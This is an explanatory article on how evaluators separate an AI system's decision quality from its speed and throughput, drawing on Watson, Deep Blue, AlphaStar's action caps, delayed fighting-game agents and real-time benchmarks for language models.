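# Separating strategic competence from speed and throughput when measuring AI capability

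## What speed, throughput and strategic competence mean

An AI system can outperform people because it makes better decisions, acts faster, or makes far more attempts in the same time. Test scores usually combine these advantages. Evaluators, the researchers who measure what AI systems can do, try to separate them by slowing a system down, limiting its computation, or setting a deadline. The distinction also matters for policy because AI companies and governments require extra safeguards for systems that reach a set level of dangerous ability, known as a capability threshold.

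One well-documented case is Watson, a question-answering system that IBM built to play the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. In February 2011 it played a televised two-game match against Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, arguably the two best contestants the show has had. Watson finished with $77,147, Jennings with $24,000 and Rutter with $21,600, according to *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!* (Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues, 2014). People then argued about whether Watson had won because of its knowledge or its speed on the buzzer.

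On *Jeopardy!* the host reads a clue aloud, a light comes on when he finishes, and the first player to press a buzzer gets to answer. Anyone who presses before the light loses a fifth of a second (The New Yorker, 2011). A hand surgeon told the magazine that a person needs about 300 milliseconds to recognise a signal and another 100 to press. Jennings wrote in Slate after the match that the fastest thumb wins games between humans more often than the fastest brain, and that Watson "couldn't be beaten on speed". He explains on his website that every contestant has passed the same hard test, so most of them can answer most of the questions, and timing separates them.

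IBM disagreed that Watson had an unfair advantage on the buzzer. Gondek wrote in *How Watson “sees,” “hears,” and “speaks” to play Jeopardy!* (2010) that Watson had to press the same type of buzzer with a mechanical plunger and could only react to the light that signals when players may buzz. The best humans anticipate the end of the host's sentence, and they sometimes beat Watson's best possible reaction time. Speed was also part of the goal from the start, since Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010) described the project as an attempt to compete with human champions in real time. A researcher at UMBC, a university in Maryland, suspected that Watson had a different head start, because it received each clue as text while the humans had to read it as the host talked. He was not sure this was unfair, since people and computers each have natural strengths.

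The IBM team's figures show that the buzzer gave Watson a large advantage. Tesauro and colleagues estimated that when Watson and two players of the very highest class all tried to buzz in, Watson would get the first try at the clue about 70% of the time and each human about 15%. Three equally quick players would each get it a third of the time. Such contests were usual at that level. The team estimated that the ten best players in the historical record tried to answer about 86% of clues and were right on about 92% of those.

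The same team also measured what Watson's decisions were worth with its thumb and its knowledge left alone. Some clues, called Daily Doubles, go only to the player who picks them, and that player must first place a bet. Watson's software estimated *p*, its chance of answering correctly, and used a neural network trained on millions of simulated games to estimate *V*, the probability of winning the game from a given score. For each possible bet *b* from a score *S* it computed

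*p* × *V*(*S* + *b*) + (1 − *p*) × *V*(*S* − *b*)

and took the bet with the highest value, after an allowance for risk. In one practice game Watson led with 11,000 against 4,200 for each opponent, put its chance at 75%, and bet 6,700. Human contestants rarely bet more than 5,000. On the last Daily Double of a game their bets cost them, on average, between 2.9 and 4.0 percentage points of winning probability, mostly through caution. Watson's bets cost it about a quarter of a point. Better betting, clue selection and buzzing decisions together raised its simulated win rate from 50% to 70%.

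Three evenly matched Jeopardy! players would each win a third of their games. Watson won half with fast buzzing, broad knowledge and simple strategies, and 70% when good strategies replaced the simple ones. These win rates don't show how much each advantage contributed, because the advantages interacted. The player who gave the last correct answer usually chooses the next clue, so fast buzzing also gave Watson more chances to find Daily Doubles and bet well on them. Interactions like this are one reason some critics think the distinction between strategic competence and speed or throughput is incoherent.

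### Definitions and a small example

Strategic competence is how good a system's decisions are, given what it knows and how much time and computation it may use. Watson's betting is an example. Under this definition, a contestant who misses a question about an opera they have never heard of is not a worse strategist for it.

Speed is how quickly one running copy of a system perceives, decides and acts. Throughput is how much work the system does per unit of time, counting all actions, attempts and copies. Watson needed both on Jeopardy!. Its mechanical thumb pressed the buzzer quickly, and about 3,000 processor cores worked on each clue so that an answer would usually be ready when the light signaled that players could buzz in.

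Suppose a contest gives each entrant an hour to solve as many puzzles as possible. A baseline entrant spends ten minutes on each puzzle and solves half of those it tries, so it attempts six and solves three. One rival works at the same pace but never fails, so it solves six. A second fails as often as the baseline but needs only five minutes per puzzle, so it attempts twelve and solves six. A third is two copies of the baseline working side by side, which together attempt twelve and solve six. All three rivals double the baseline's score, so they can't be told apart by score alone.

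Other rules would separate the entrants. If there is one puzzle, one answer and no deadline, only the entrant that never fails has an edge over the baseline. If the first correct answer wins and everyone can solve the puzzle, the five-minute entrant wins. The pair of copies has the same throughput as that entrant, twelve attempts an hour, but still needs ten minutes to answer anything. Copies do best where someone can check answers easily. If each copy solves a puzzle half the time and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* copies succeeds is 1 − (1/2)ⁿ, which is 75% for two copies and 99.9% for ten.

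### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

The best-known version of this split comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which describes three ways a mind might far exceed the human one. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) quotes his definitions. A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains. A quality superintelligence is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter".

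Speed corresponds to Bostrom's speed superintelligence, throughput roughly to his collective superintelligence, and strategic competence roughly to his quality superintelligence. His definition of quality superintelligence includes a minimum speed, so a brilliant machine that took a year to write each sentence would not qualify. A collective can improve through better organisation, without adding members, and this may improve its decisions as well as its output.

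*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, compares intelligence to baking, where a better baker may bake a cake faster, bake more cakes, or bake better cakes. It distinguishes speed from numbers with the example of looking for a fact on the internet. Someone who worked ten times as fast would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching separately would find it only a little sooner than one. Numbers help when a task divides into parts, but communication between the parts adds overhead. The guide infers that a fast system can do anything a comparable collective can, at least as well. It acknowledges that groups bring varied knowledge and approaches, but argues that a single fast system could try varied approaches one after another.

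Bostrom expects the differences between forms of superintelligence to matter less in the long run, because each form could eventually create the others. He says they have the same "indirect reach" but differ in "direct reach", meaning the tasks each can already do well. A test of an AI system on a particular task under particular limits measures something much closer to direct reach.

Parallel hardware always adds throughput, but it produces a single answer sooner only if the work can be divided. Wilks (2019), in a lecture that discusses Bostrom's book, confuses throughput with speed when he argues that speed is hard to relate to any advance in a program's intelligence because enough parallel hardware can always supply more of it. He is more convincing when he separates speed from quality, and Trazzi and Yampolskiy reach a similar conclusion in their work on AI safety. They propose capping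 a future general AI's operations per second at the human level, but warn that a machine held to human speed could still be qualitatively superintelligent.

Money buys throughput more directly than it buys speed or strategic competence. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), estimates that better chips, larger investments and more efficient algorithms together increase effective compute about tenfold a year. Another decade at that rate would multiply effective compute by 10 billion, enough to run more copies than there are people on Earth for every copy that can run today. The report acknowledges large uncertainty about the rate. It also describes superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of humans, a standard that already includes a good deal of human throughput.

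### Deep Blue and the value of search

A dispute like the one over Watson arose in chess more than a decade earlier. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match. The machine examined an average of 200 million positions a second, according to its designers' slides for Hot Chips, a conference on chip design. At three minutes a move, that is 36 billion positions per move, and a human grandmaster considers only a tiny fraction of that number. To sceptics, the win seemed to owe more to computing speed than to skill at chess.

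In their slides, the designers describe chip speed as "secondary". They wanted to fit onto one chip every evaluation term (a rule for judging how good a position is) from the chess books, plus terms to cover the known weaknesses of computer players. *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips* (Hsu, 1999) also calls speed secondary but still important. Hsu's forecast about search volume was that a redesigned chip searching about 30 million positions a second might let a desktop computer defeat the world champion.

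Much of Deep Blue's search volume came from its large number of chips. Each of its 480 chess chips could search 2 to 2.5 million positions a second, for a combined total of about a billion, but the whole machine averaged roughly a fifth of that.

Whether Deep Blue's searching counts as skill depends on what the comparison holds equal. Tournament rules give both players the same amount of time, and under them Deep Blue played well enough to win. If both players had been allowed to examine the same number of positions, Kasparov would surely have won easily. A claim about strategic competence therefore needs to state how much time and computation each player is allowed, because changing those limits can reverse the ranking.

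### Four controls

Evaluators of current systems constantly have to choose such allowances, and they use a few more terms when they do. An agent is a program that pursues a goal by repeatedly acting, observing the result and choosing its next action. A token is the unit of text that a language model reads or writes, often a word or part of a word, and evaluators count tokens as a rough measure of how much a model has computed. An Elo rating is a number calculated from a player's wins, draws and losses, and the gap between two players' ratings predicts how well one will score against the other. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets evaluators compare systems.

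An action-rate cap limits how many actions a system may take in a given period. DeepMind put one on AlphaStar, its program for the video game *StarCraft II*. A reaction delay sets the shortest time between an event and the system's first response. IBM could have used one on *Jeopardy!* to delay Watson's buzzer presses until it won only a third of the contested buzzes. A token budget stops a language model after a set number of tokens, and a wall-clock limit stops any system after a set amount of real time.

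| Control | What it holds fixed | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| Action-rate cap | The most actions a system may take in a given period | How soon it reacts, how precise each action is, and how much it computes between actions |
| Reaction delay | The shortest time from an event to the first response | How many actions follow, how precise they are, and how well the system anticipates events |
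| Token budget | The number of tokens in one attempt | How fast the tokens come, how much computation each one takes, and how many attempts or copies run |
| Wall-clock limit | The elapsed real time | How much computation fits into that time, on how many processors and in how many copies |

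## Caps on actions per minute

In StarCraft II, two players run competing economies and armies on one map. Each starts with a small base and a few workers, who gather resources for buildings, technology and soldiers. A player who loses every building loses the game. Players see the enemy only where their own units are, so they have to scout and guess. Each player chooses one of three races, Protoss, Terran or Zerg, and most professionals specialise in one. Both sides give orders continuously, without taking turns, for about ten minutes, and a human sees only one screen of a much larger map at a time.

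Speed matters a great deal in StarCraft because a player who controls each soldier well can beat a larger army. Players therefore track their actions per minute (APM), and professionals make more than 300, according to Scientific American. Programs aren't limited by hand speed, and some older StarCraft bots made tens of thousands of actions per minute. Yet *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) reports that no earlier bot had beaten a professional or even a strong amateur. Speed without good decisions was not enough, but these results don't show how much speed helps a program that also decides well.

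### The matches against TLO and MaNa

On 12 December 2018 DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat Dario Wünsch, a professional known as TLO, by five games to none. TLO specialises in Zerg but played Protoss, the only race AlphaStar had learned. A week later, after more training, AlphaStar beat Grzegorz Komincz, known as MaNa, by the same score. He was one of the world's strongest professionals and was playing his usual race. DeepMind kept both results secret until 24 January 2019.

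DeepMind's 2019 post *AlphaStar* reported that AlphaStar averaged 277 actions a minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and that its average delay between observing and acting was 350 milliseconds. DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions, "rather than superior click-rate, faster reaction times, or the raw interface".

Five days later DeepMind clarified that TLO's figure was so high because he used rapid-fire hotkeys, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's. This weakened the argument considerably, because an average over a whole game is a poor measure of speed in the few seconds when a battle is won or lost.

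In these matches, DeepMind limited AlphaStar to a rate of 600 actions per minute over any five seconds, 400 over fifteen, 320 over thirty and 300 over sixty. This meant it could make up to 50 actions in five seconds but only 300 in a minute. DeepMind took these values from human statistics. But people waste many of their actions, so a program that wastes fewer can do much more under the same limit.

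### What the players did with their actions

Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, went through the recorded commands to see what each side had used its speed for. In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar had the lower average, 180 APM against 270. It also had the lower peak over five seconds, 495 against 615. (These averages are lower than DeepMind's because they cover a single game, and perhaps because the software he used leaves out some actions.)

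MaNa reached his peak actions per minute early in the game, when little was happening, by switching rapidly between his workers and his main building without giving either a new order, possibly to warm up his fingers. AlphaStar's peak came in the battle that probably decided the game, when it moved units separately, concentrated fire on the most vulnerable enemies, lifted others off the ground to disable them, and kept production going at its base.

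Players distinguish actions per minute (APM) from effective actions per minute (EPM), which leaves out redundant inputs. Korzekwa played one game against the built-in computer opponent normally, at 50 APM, and another with as many pointless clicks as he could fit in, at 130 APM, and did about equally well in both. *Society of Mind Meets Real-Time Strategy* (2025), which counts executed actions in 68 professional games, shows a steady rise until about the twelfth minute, as players get more units and options. MaNa's early APM peak came when there was little useful to do.

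Korzekwa measured peak APM in 15 games between professionals. The players often reached 550 to 600 APM over five seconds outside combat, but usually peaked at 200 to 350 in combat. He was not confident that anyone had exceeded 400 to 450 in combat without spam clicks or orders to the base inflating the count. One player won a game with a combat peak of only 215. AlphaStar's lowest peak in any of its five wins over MaNa was just under 500, and it averaged more than 400 for five seconds of combat on 14 occasions.

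Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar's speed advantage was large enough to have substantially influenced the match, and that AlphaStar probably won because of it. The first conclusion is better supported than the second. He judged by eye which moments counted as combat, he is not an expert player, and his software could misplace events by a few seconds. But the speed gap is wide, and he deliberately compared AlphaStar with fast humans. We can't tell from the recordings whether AlphaStar would have lost at human speed. In *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020), Korzekwa took the match as evidence that AlphaStar played at a broadly high professional level, but noted that it would compare less favourably if it could not give commands faster than a human.

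AlphaStar also had an advantage that APM doesn't measure. In its ten wins, it could see all visible units on the map at once, while TLO and MaNa had to move a camera to view different areas. This saved AlphaStar actions and made it easier to fight in several places at once. On the day of the announcement, MaNa won a game against a new version that had to move a camera. He repeatedly landed small forces in its base, and it marched its whole army back and forth in response.

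MaNa's win may have had causes other than the camera. The new version had trained for only seven days, half as long as the agents that beat him, and he may have found a weakness that all of them had. DeepMind reported that the camera version was almost as strong in its internal ratings as the version without a camera. In a later test by Vinyals and colleagues, using a camera modestly reduced how often agents trained only to imitate humans beat the game's built-in "elite" opponent, from 96% to 87%.

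### The tighter cap of 2019

In July 2019 DeepMind entered a new version of AlphaStar in the ordinary online rankings in Europe, where it played anonymously against people who had agreed to take part. This version could play all three races and had to use a camera. It also had a stricter cap of 22 non-duplicate actions in any five seconds, which DeepMind set in consultation with professional players, including TLO.

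DeepMind's second *AlphaStar* post, from October 2019, defines an action in a footnote. One agent action includes selecting units, choosing an ability and picking a target, and the game's counter may record it as up to three actions. The agent's limit of 22 actions per five seconds, or 264 a minute, can therefore appear as up to 792 actions per minute (APM) on the game's counter. Moving the camera also counts towards the agent's limit, but the game's counter doesn't record it.

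The new AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three races. Vinyals and colleagues placed it above 99.8% of ranked players. In its final test it won 25 of 30 games as Protoss, 18 of 30 as Terran and 18 of 30 as Zerg. The same paper gives effective actions per minute for AlphaStar and for human players:

| Race | AlphaStar: average | Humans: average | AlphaStar: 99.9th percentile | Humans: 99.9th percentile | AlphaStar: maximum | Humans: maximum |
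|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | 183 | 174 | 487 | 671 | 571 | 873 |
| Protoss | 187 | 165 | 503 | 739 | 587 | 1,814 |
| Zerg | 211 | 205 | 655 | 1,259 | 823 | 4,166 |

Measured in EPM, AlphaStar's averages are 3% to 13% above the human ones, and its peaks are well below them. The lower peaks are weak evidence of fairness, because the human peaks probably overstate how fast people make decisions. A peak of 4,166 EPM is 69 actions a second, which is more decisions than anyone can make. The likely explanation is that the player was holding down a key. Korzekwa found that Zerg players order many units at once this way, and that a keyboard with altered settings can repeat a key more than 100 times a second. EPM removes some wasted inputs, but it still counts a held key as many actions.

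Neither measure captures precision. AlphaStar could select any set of units directly, which people do less flexibly with hotkeys. But it aimed on a coarse grid, and Vinyals and colleagues judged it less accurate than a human inside the camera view. TLO, who advised on the limits and co-authored their paper, thought its control was excellent but not beyond what a human could theoretically achieve.

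AlphaStar's poor decisions became easier to see once the cap had removed most of its speed advantage. Korzekwa looked at games that players believed they had played against it. Its highest rate was 380 APM, reached outside combat, but it sometimes walled itself into its own base, crowded its army into a bottleneck, or stuck to a failing plan. MaNa, a professional player, told DeepMind that he could still spot weaknesses.

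The ratings also suggest that AlphaStar had become weaker relative to TLO. Vinyals and colleagues estimated TLO's rating at 6,334, above AlphaStar's 6,275 as Protoss, 6,048 as Terran and 5,835 as Zerg. Less than a year earlier, AlphaStar had beaten him 5–0, though he was playing his second-best race. The cap may have caused some of that decline, but DeepMind had also changed the camera, maps, races and training.

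### Why a five-second cap still allows bursts

A cap over a window of time leaves the timing of the actions within it free. Suppose a program may make *N* actions in any *W* seconds, and needs at least *g* seconds between one action and the next. Then

long-run limit = 60 × *N* / *W* actions per minute

burst limit = 60 / *g* actions per minute, for about *N* × *g* seconds

For AlphaStar, *N* is 22 and *W* is 5, which gives the long-run limit of 264 actions a minute. The game advances in steps of 45 milliseconds, so if the program acted on every step, it would use all 22 actions in about one second, a rate of 1,333 a minute. It would then have to wait four seconds. Lowering *N* shortens such a burst but doesn't slow it down. Slowing it down would require a shorter window or a minimum gap between actions.

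It is unclear whether AlphaStar had another rule of this kind. *DeepMind Research on Ladder*, a July 2019 notice to players from the game company Blizzard Entertainment, mentions caps "per minute and per second". The Methods section of the paper by Vinyals and colleagues lists only the five-second cap. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *I spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft*, Vinyals says there were also longer windows, to keep the average reasonable. Longer windows do not prevent a one-second burst.

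AlphaStar probably didn't act at close to that limit for long. It chose when to look at the game next and waited 370 milliseconds on average, which allows 13 or 14 actions in five seconds. Its computation and network connection added about 110 milliseconds between seeing a frame and acting on it. If it had to finish each such cycle before starting another, 22 actions would take at least 2.4 seconds. Measurements like Korzekwa's can't show whether it acted in shorter bursts, because averaging over five seconds makes a one-second burst followed by four seconds of rest look like a steady pace.

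It also matters that the new rule counts only non-duplicate actions. According to Boing Boing's summary, a critic named Pietikäinen argued that the first AlphaStar was so fast because it had picked up spam clicking from human games and couldn't unlearn it. On this account, DeepMind then had to loosen the cap so that useless clicks wouldn't use up the whole allowance, and AlphaStar found strategies that depended on superhuman bursts. Ignoring duplicates removes much of that problem. Vinyals and colleagues also tested different caps on the agent that only imitated humans, by having it play against itself, and found that the 22-action limit did not affect its performance. An agent with human habits could evidently manage under a strict cap by then, but this doesn't show whether the January version could have.

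### Training under tighter and looser caps

In *An Overdue Post on AlphaStar, Part 2*, the machine-learning researcher Irpan (2019) expected that a stricter limit on bursts would make AlphaStar's existing strategies falter, but suspected that with enough training it would find new ones that worked. Capping a finished agent is a different experiment from training a new one under the cap. A finished agent may fail because its plans assume that it can act quickly, while a new agent can learn plans that need fewer actions.

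Vinyals and colleagues trained agents under caps on actions per minute that ranged from zero to twice the standard cap, plus one agent with no cap. They rated each agent on an Elo scale where 0 is the rating of a bot that never acts.

| Cap, as a share of the standard one | Agent actions per minute allowed | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 26 | 1,145 |
| 25% | 66 | 1,419 |
| 50% | 132 | 1,536 |
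| 100% | 264 | 1,540 |
| 200% | 528 | 1,411 |
| No cap | No limit | 1,392 |

In this simplified set-up, the agents played only Protoss against Protoss, on one map, with limited training and without the specialised opponents that the full system practised against. Each rating is based on 11,000 games, so it should measure the tested agent precisely. But a second training run under the same cap might have produced an agent with a different rating, and the four-point difference between the 50% and 100% caps is too small to mean anything.

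An agent with half the standard allowance of actions performed about as well as one with the full allowance. Even a tenth of the allowance was enough for a rating of 1,145, well above the 603 of the game's elite bot and also above the 936 of an agent that had only imitated humans. The imitation agent had never learned from playing against other agents, and this learning evidently improved performance more than a large number of extra actions did. Removing all human data reduced the rating to only 149, a far larger drop than any cap caused except a complete ban on actions.

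These results are the best evidence in the AlphaStar case that good play did not depend on a high action rate. They are evidence of strategic competence in a broad sense, since the agent with few actions had to choose which ones were worth making. But the rating does not separate sensible long-term planning from perfect choice of targets in a fight. The agents also played only against other programs, and DeepMind never entered the 10% agent in the online rankings, so nobody knows how it would have done against people.

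The fall in ratings under looser caps is more surprising. An agent with no cap could play exactly like one with a cap, so having more actions available can't make the best possible play worse. The problem must have arisen during learning. The paper suggests that the faster agents may have spent more effort refining their control of units in battle and less on learning diverse strategies.

TLO saw something similar during development. He told Rock Paper Shotgun that before the limits, AlphaStar often favoured a single type of unit and ended games with one perfectly executed attack, and that its play became more diverse very quickly after the restrictions came in. His observation is informed by his involvement in the project, but it is not a controlled test. The lower ratings may also reflect a mismatch between the opponents an agent trained against and those used to rate it. These agents practised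 largely against copies of themselves, so an agent without a cap would have prepared for very fast opponents, but its test opponents came from the main training programme and presumably played under the standard cap.

A speed cap removes an unfair advantage at test time, but when applied during training it may also change which skills an agent acquires. If so, comparing capped and uncapped agents would be a poor way to estimate what speed alone contributes, because the two would have learned to play differently.

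### Action speed and rank among human players

Nobody can train the same person twice under two different caps, so studies of human players have to rely on correlations. In *Video Game Telemetry as a Critical Tool in the Study of Complex Skill Learning*, Thompson, Blair and colleagues (2013) collected one recorded game from each of 3,360 players, from Bronze, the lowest league, to full-time professionals. They trained classifiers to distinguish players in different leagues, usually two leagues apart, and looked at which measurements the classifiers relied on most.

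Action latency, the time between moving the view to a new place and giving the first order there, was one of the two best predictors in four of the five main comparisons. It averaged 720 milliseconds across the sample. When Diamond players (roughly the top fifth) were compared with professionals, action latency fell to fourth place, behind APM. How often players selected units by hotkey also became a very strong predictor at that level. The classifiers were most useful in the middle of the range, where they distinguished Platinum from Masters players with 81% accuracy, compared with 57% for always guessing the larger group. For Diamond players and professionals, the figures were 97% and 94%.

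Better players gave orders faster, but the number of orders they gave each time they looked at a place stayed relatively stable across the leagues. A Bronze player typically spent about five seconds looking at one place and gave a little more than four orders before moving on. A professional gave about the same number in roughly half the time.

The study doesn't show whether speed makes players better. Practice might improve both speed and judgement, and someone who already knows what to do will act sooner. Thompson and colleagues suggest that routine tasks become automatic, which frees up attention for others. For example, the rate at which players trained new workers helped to distinguish the lower leagues from each other but not Diamond players from professionals, perhaps because everyone at that level could do it without thinking.

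A count of actions also doesn't measure how many decisions a person makes. According to many theories of skill learning, people group basic movements into sequences that are easy to perform. Thompson, McColeman and colleagues tested predictions from this idea on nearly a million sequences of StarCraft actions in *Using video game telemetry data to research motor chunking, action latencies*. If the theories are right, a professional may press five keys to carry out a single decision.

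A former semi-professional player, commenting on *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* on the online forum LessWrong, called the whole debate over APM misguided. In this player's view, being good at StarCraft means working out the right actions very fast. The human data fit that view well, since speed and rank rise together throughout. But DeepMind's agents show that a program can play well without being fast. The agent with a tenth of the standard allowance could have sustained at most about 79 APM on the game's counter, well below the 117 that players in the 2013 study averaged, but it was still rated far above the elite bot. It is harder to say whether any cap makes a contest between people and machines fair, because they differ in many ways besides speed.

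### Action budgets for language models

Language models have the opposite problem from AlphaStar, because they have extensive knowledge of games but often take too long to choose an action. *JEV-Star* (2026) divides the work in StarCraft II between two models. GPT-6 sets goals and spending priorities, and a faster model called JEV picks the individual actions. The pair won two games against the hardest built-in opponent that doesn't cheat. The faster model needs the slower one because a high action rate doesn't help much if a controller keeps choosing legal, affordable actions but never saves enough to expand its economy, or if it switches between attack and retreat without finishing either.

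Some benchmarks now fix the number of actions per decision instead of per minute. *GameWorld* (2026) requires mouse-and-keyboard agents to give exactly one action per response, although they may press several keys together. This prevents agents from gaining an advantage by putting a series of commands in one response. In a real-time game, however, a model that responds twice as fast still gets twice as many actions.

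*ROAR* (2026), a benchmark built on a multiplayer shooting game, reports a model's "effective action frequency", the share of game steps in which it has a valid new action ready. If no valid action is ready, the game carries out a default action. A low figure can mean that the model chooses good actions but too slowly for the game, or that it responds in time but with invalid actions.

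## Reaction delays for fast agents and pauses for slow ones

A cap on actions per minute limits how often a program acts, but not how soon it responds. Response time matters most in fighting games, where a player who sees an attack coming early enough can avoid it. *Super Smash Bros. Melee*, a 2001 Nintendo fighting game, runs at 60 frames a second, so a program that responds to every frame reacts within 17 milliseconds, while the average person takes about 250 milliseconds.

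*Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes Melee agents that surpassed professional players while reacting in 33 milliseconds. The paper calls this reaction speed the main criticism of its agents, but adds that their character, Captain Falcon, gains less than most from fast reactions because his attacks take about 250 milliseconds to become active. Agents trained with a delay of two or four frames were fairly strong. Performance dropped sharply at six to ten frames (100 to 167 milliseconds), which is still faster than people react.

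### How a delay changes the decision

To delay an agent by *d* steps, researchers put a queue of *d* actions between the agent and the game. At step *t*, the agent sees the state *s*(*t*) and chooses an action *a*(*t*), which joins the back of the queue. The game first carries out the *d* actions already in the queue, which the agent can no longer change, and then carries out *a*(*t*) in state *s*(*t* + *d*).

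An agent that looks only at *s*(*t*) can't tell what situation its action will land in. It may order an attack when an earlier order has already sent its character into the air. To choose well, it has to take the queue into account as well, so the state it works from becomes

*s*(*t*), *a*(*t* − *d*), …, *a*(*t* − 1)

If the agent can choose among |*A*| actions, a delay of *d* steps multiplies the number of possible states by |*A*|^*d*. With ten actions and a delay of six steps, that is a factor of one million.

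*At Human Speed* (Firoiu, Ju and Tenenbaum, 2018) compensates for reaction delay by training a network to predict the next state from the current state and an action. The agent starts from what it sees now and applies the network once for each action in the queue to estimate *s*(*t* + *d*). It then chooses an action for that estimated state. The idea comes from human perception. People can return a tennis serve despite slow reactions because the brain constantly anticipates where moving objects will be.

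A reaction delay removes an advantage in speed, but it also makes the result depend more on prediction. If a game and its players were perfectly predictable, a good enough predictor would play just as well with the delay as without it. Against a real opponent, the delay weakens an agent to the extent that it fails to foresee what happens, so two agents with the same delay may lose very different amounts of strength.

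Anticipating an opponent's plans seems to be part of strategic competence, but predicting where a falling character will be in a fifth of a second is a much narrower skill. The network in *At Human Speed* treated the opponent as part of the environment and did not model it separately.

### Experiments with delayed agents

Firoiu and colleagues first measured how delays affect ordinary agents by training them on six Atari games with delays of up to 333 milliseconds. Longer delays significantly lowered scores on five of the games and had mixed effects on *Ms. Pac-Man*.

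They then trained three Melee agents with a delay of 200 milliseconds, or four of the agent's steps. One made no predictions, one predicted two steps ahead and one predicted all four. Against the game's built-in opponent, the two predictive agents did slightly worse, because that opponent is easy to exploit and they took longer to train. When the three agents trained against each other, the one that predicted all four steps won by a wide margin.

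The last test was against a professional known as Professor Pro, the top player in the UK and 41st in the world.

| Delay | Steps predicted | Days of training | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 ms | None | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| 200 ms | 6 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 233 ms | 7 | 10 | 2 | 5 |

These are too few games to show how much prediction helped against a human. They show that an agent with roughly human reactions could win games against a very strong player, though it lost more than it won. The agents also kept other advantages over humans. An agent that acts on every second frame makes 1,800 actions a minute, far more than StarCraft professionals average.

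In *Creating Pro-Level AI for a Real-Time Fighting Game Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Oh, Rho and colleagues (2019) trained agents to duel in *Blade & Soul*, an online game with a professional duelling scene. They delayed the agents' decisions by an average of 230 milliseconds, the typical reaction time of the game's professionals, and gave both sides the same type of character and the same skills. The agents won 21 of 34 games against five professionals, some in private tests and some at the 2018 world championship.

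They had trained three agents with different fighting styles by giving each different rewards. The aggressive agent, for example, lost points for every moment that passed and for keeping its distance. Each agent also played 1,000 games against a baseline program trained without these extra rewards.

| Style | Wins and losses against professionals | Win rate against the baseline program |
|---|---|---|
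| Aggressive | 11–1 | 59.5% |
| Balanced | 5–7 | 63.8% |
| Defensive | 5–5 | 63.2% |

All three agents had the same delay, so reaction time can't explain why the aggressive one did so much better against people. Oh and colleagues learned from an interview with the players that humans often need short breaks between exchanges, and the aggressive agent never allowed them any. The results against the baseline program fit this explanation, since a program doesn't need breaks and the aggressive agent had the lowest win rate of the three against it. Twelve games are a small sample, but the agent's advantage over people probably came partly from endurance, which a reaction delay doesn't reduce.

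Computing time adds to any delay that researchers impose. Firoiu and colleagues found that with a nine-step delay, their agent could no longer finish its predictions quickly enough to play in real time. *Faynt* (2026), a paper on competitive Melee agents, counts a decision as late if it takes longer than one frame. New frames arrive even while the program is still computing, so a program that is slower than the game on average falls further behind with each frame.

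### Games that pause while the model thinks

Language models fall behind this way in almost any real-time game, so evaluators who want to measure the quality of a model's decisions can pause the game until it responds.

*VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) tests models with and without pauses for thinking. The full benchmark has ten test games, mostly from the 1990s, and many of them keep running while the model thinks. The model receives only the screen and a short description of the goal and controls, and it replies with commands such as key presses. Its score is the share of the game it completes, measured by the last checkpoint it reaches. VideoGameBench Lite, which has three test games, pauses the game while the model thinks.

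The best models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 0.48% on the full benchmark and 1.6% on the Lite version, which pauses the game while the model thinks. Both models reached the same single checkpoint, 4.8% of the way through *Kirby's Dream Land*, with and without pauses. Their Lite scores are higher only because that 4.8% is averaged over three games instead of ten. GPT-4o reached the checkpoint only with pauses. When Zhang and colleagues scored progress by hand in finer detail, every model got further with pauses.

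These models had larger problems than slowness. In *The Legend of Zelda: Link's Awakening*, all of them located the first room's exit at the bottom of the screen, but then kept pressing "down" even where that could not take their character to the door.

Newer models still make many mistakes when they have time to think. *Gym-Anything-RT* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Luna, one of OpenAI's smaller models, solved only 29.8% of real-time tasks even with the environment paused. The paper also tests versions of the tasks that don't require quick action. On those that still involved reasoning about a changing scene, pausing raised Luna's success rate from 20.4% to 31.4%. On the others, the rate rose from 45.2% to 52.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

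A model's paused and live scores can differ for reasons other than its slow responses. In the results for Luna, pausing helped even on tasks where speed wasn't needed, apparently because a scene that holds still is easier to understand.

### Games that keep running

Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) built three simple games with adjustable time pressure for *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*. The player crosses a busy road in *Freeway*, collects food without hitting anything in *Snake*, and cooks with a partner in *Overcooked*. The game advances one step each time the model has produced a set number of tokens. If the model has no action ready, the game uses a default one, such as continuing in the same direction.

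One study compared a planning agent, which reasons at length, with a reactive agent, which must answer within each step. When the allowance fell from 32,000 tokens per step to 4,000, the planning agent's average score fell from 0.92 to 0.05, on a scale where 1 is the best score observed. In *Snake*, it would plan a sensible route from a position the snake had already left, then crash into a wall. The reactive agent answered in time at every setting, but its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games became harder.

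A third design, AgileThinker, runs two models at once. One keeps planning while the other acts, and the acting model can read the unfinished plan. It still scored 0.58 under the greatest time pressure. Some of that gain may come from running two models in parallel, which increases throughput.

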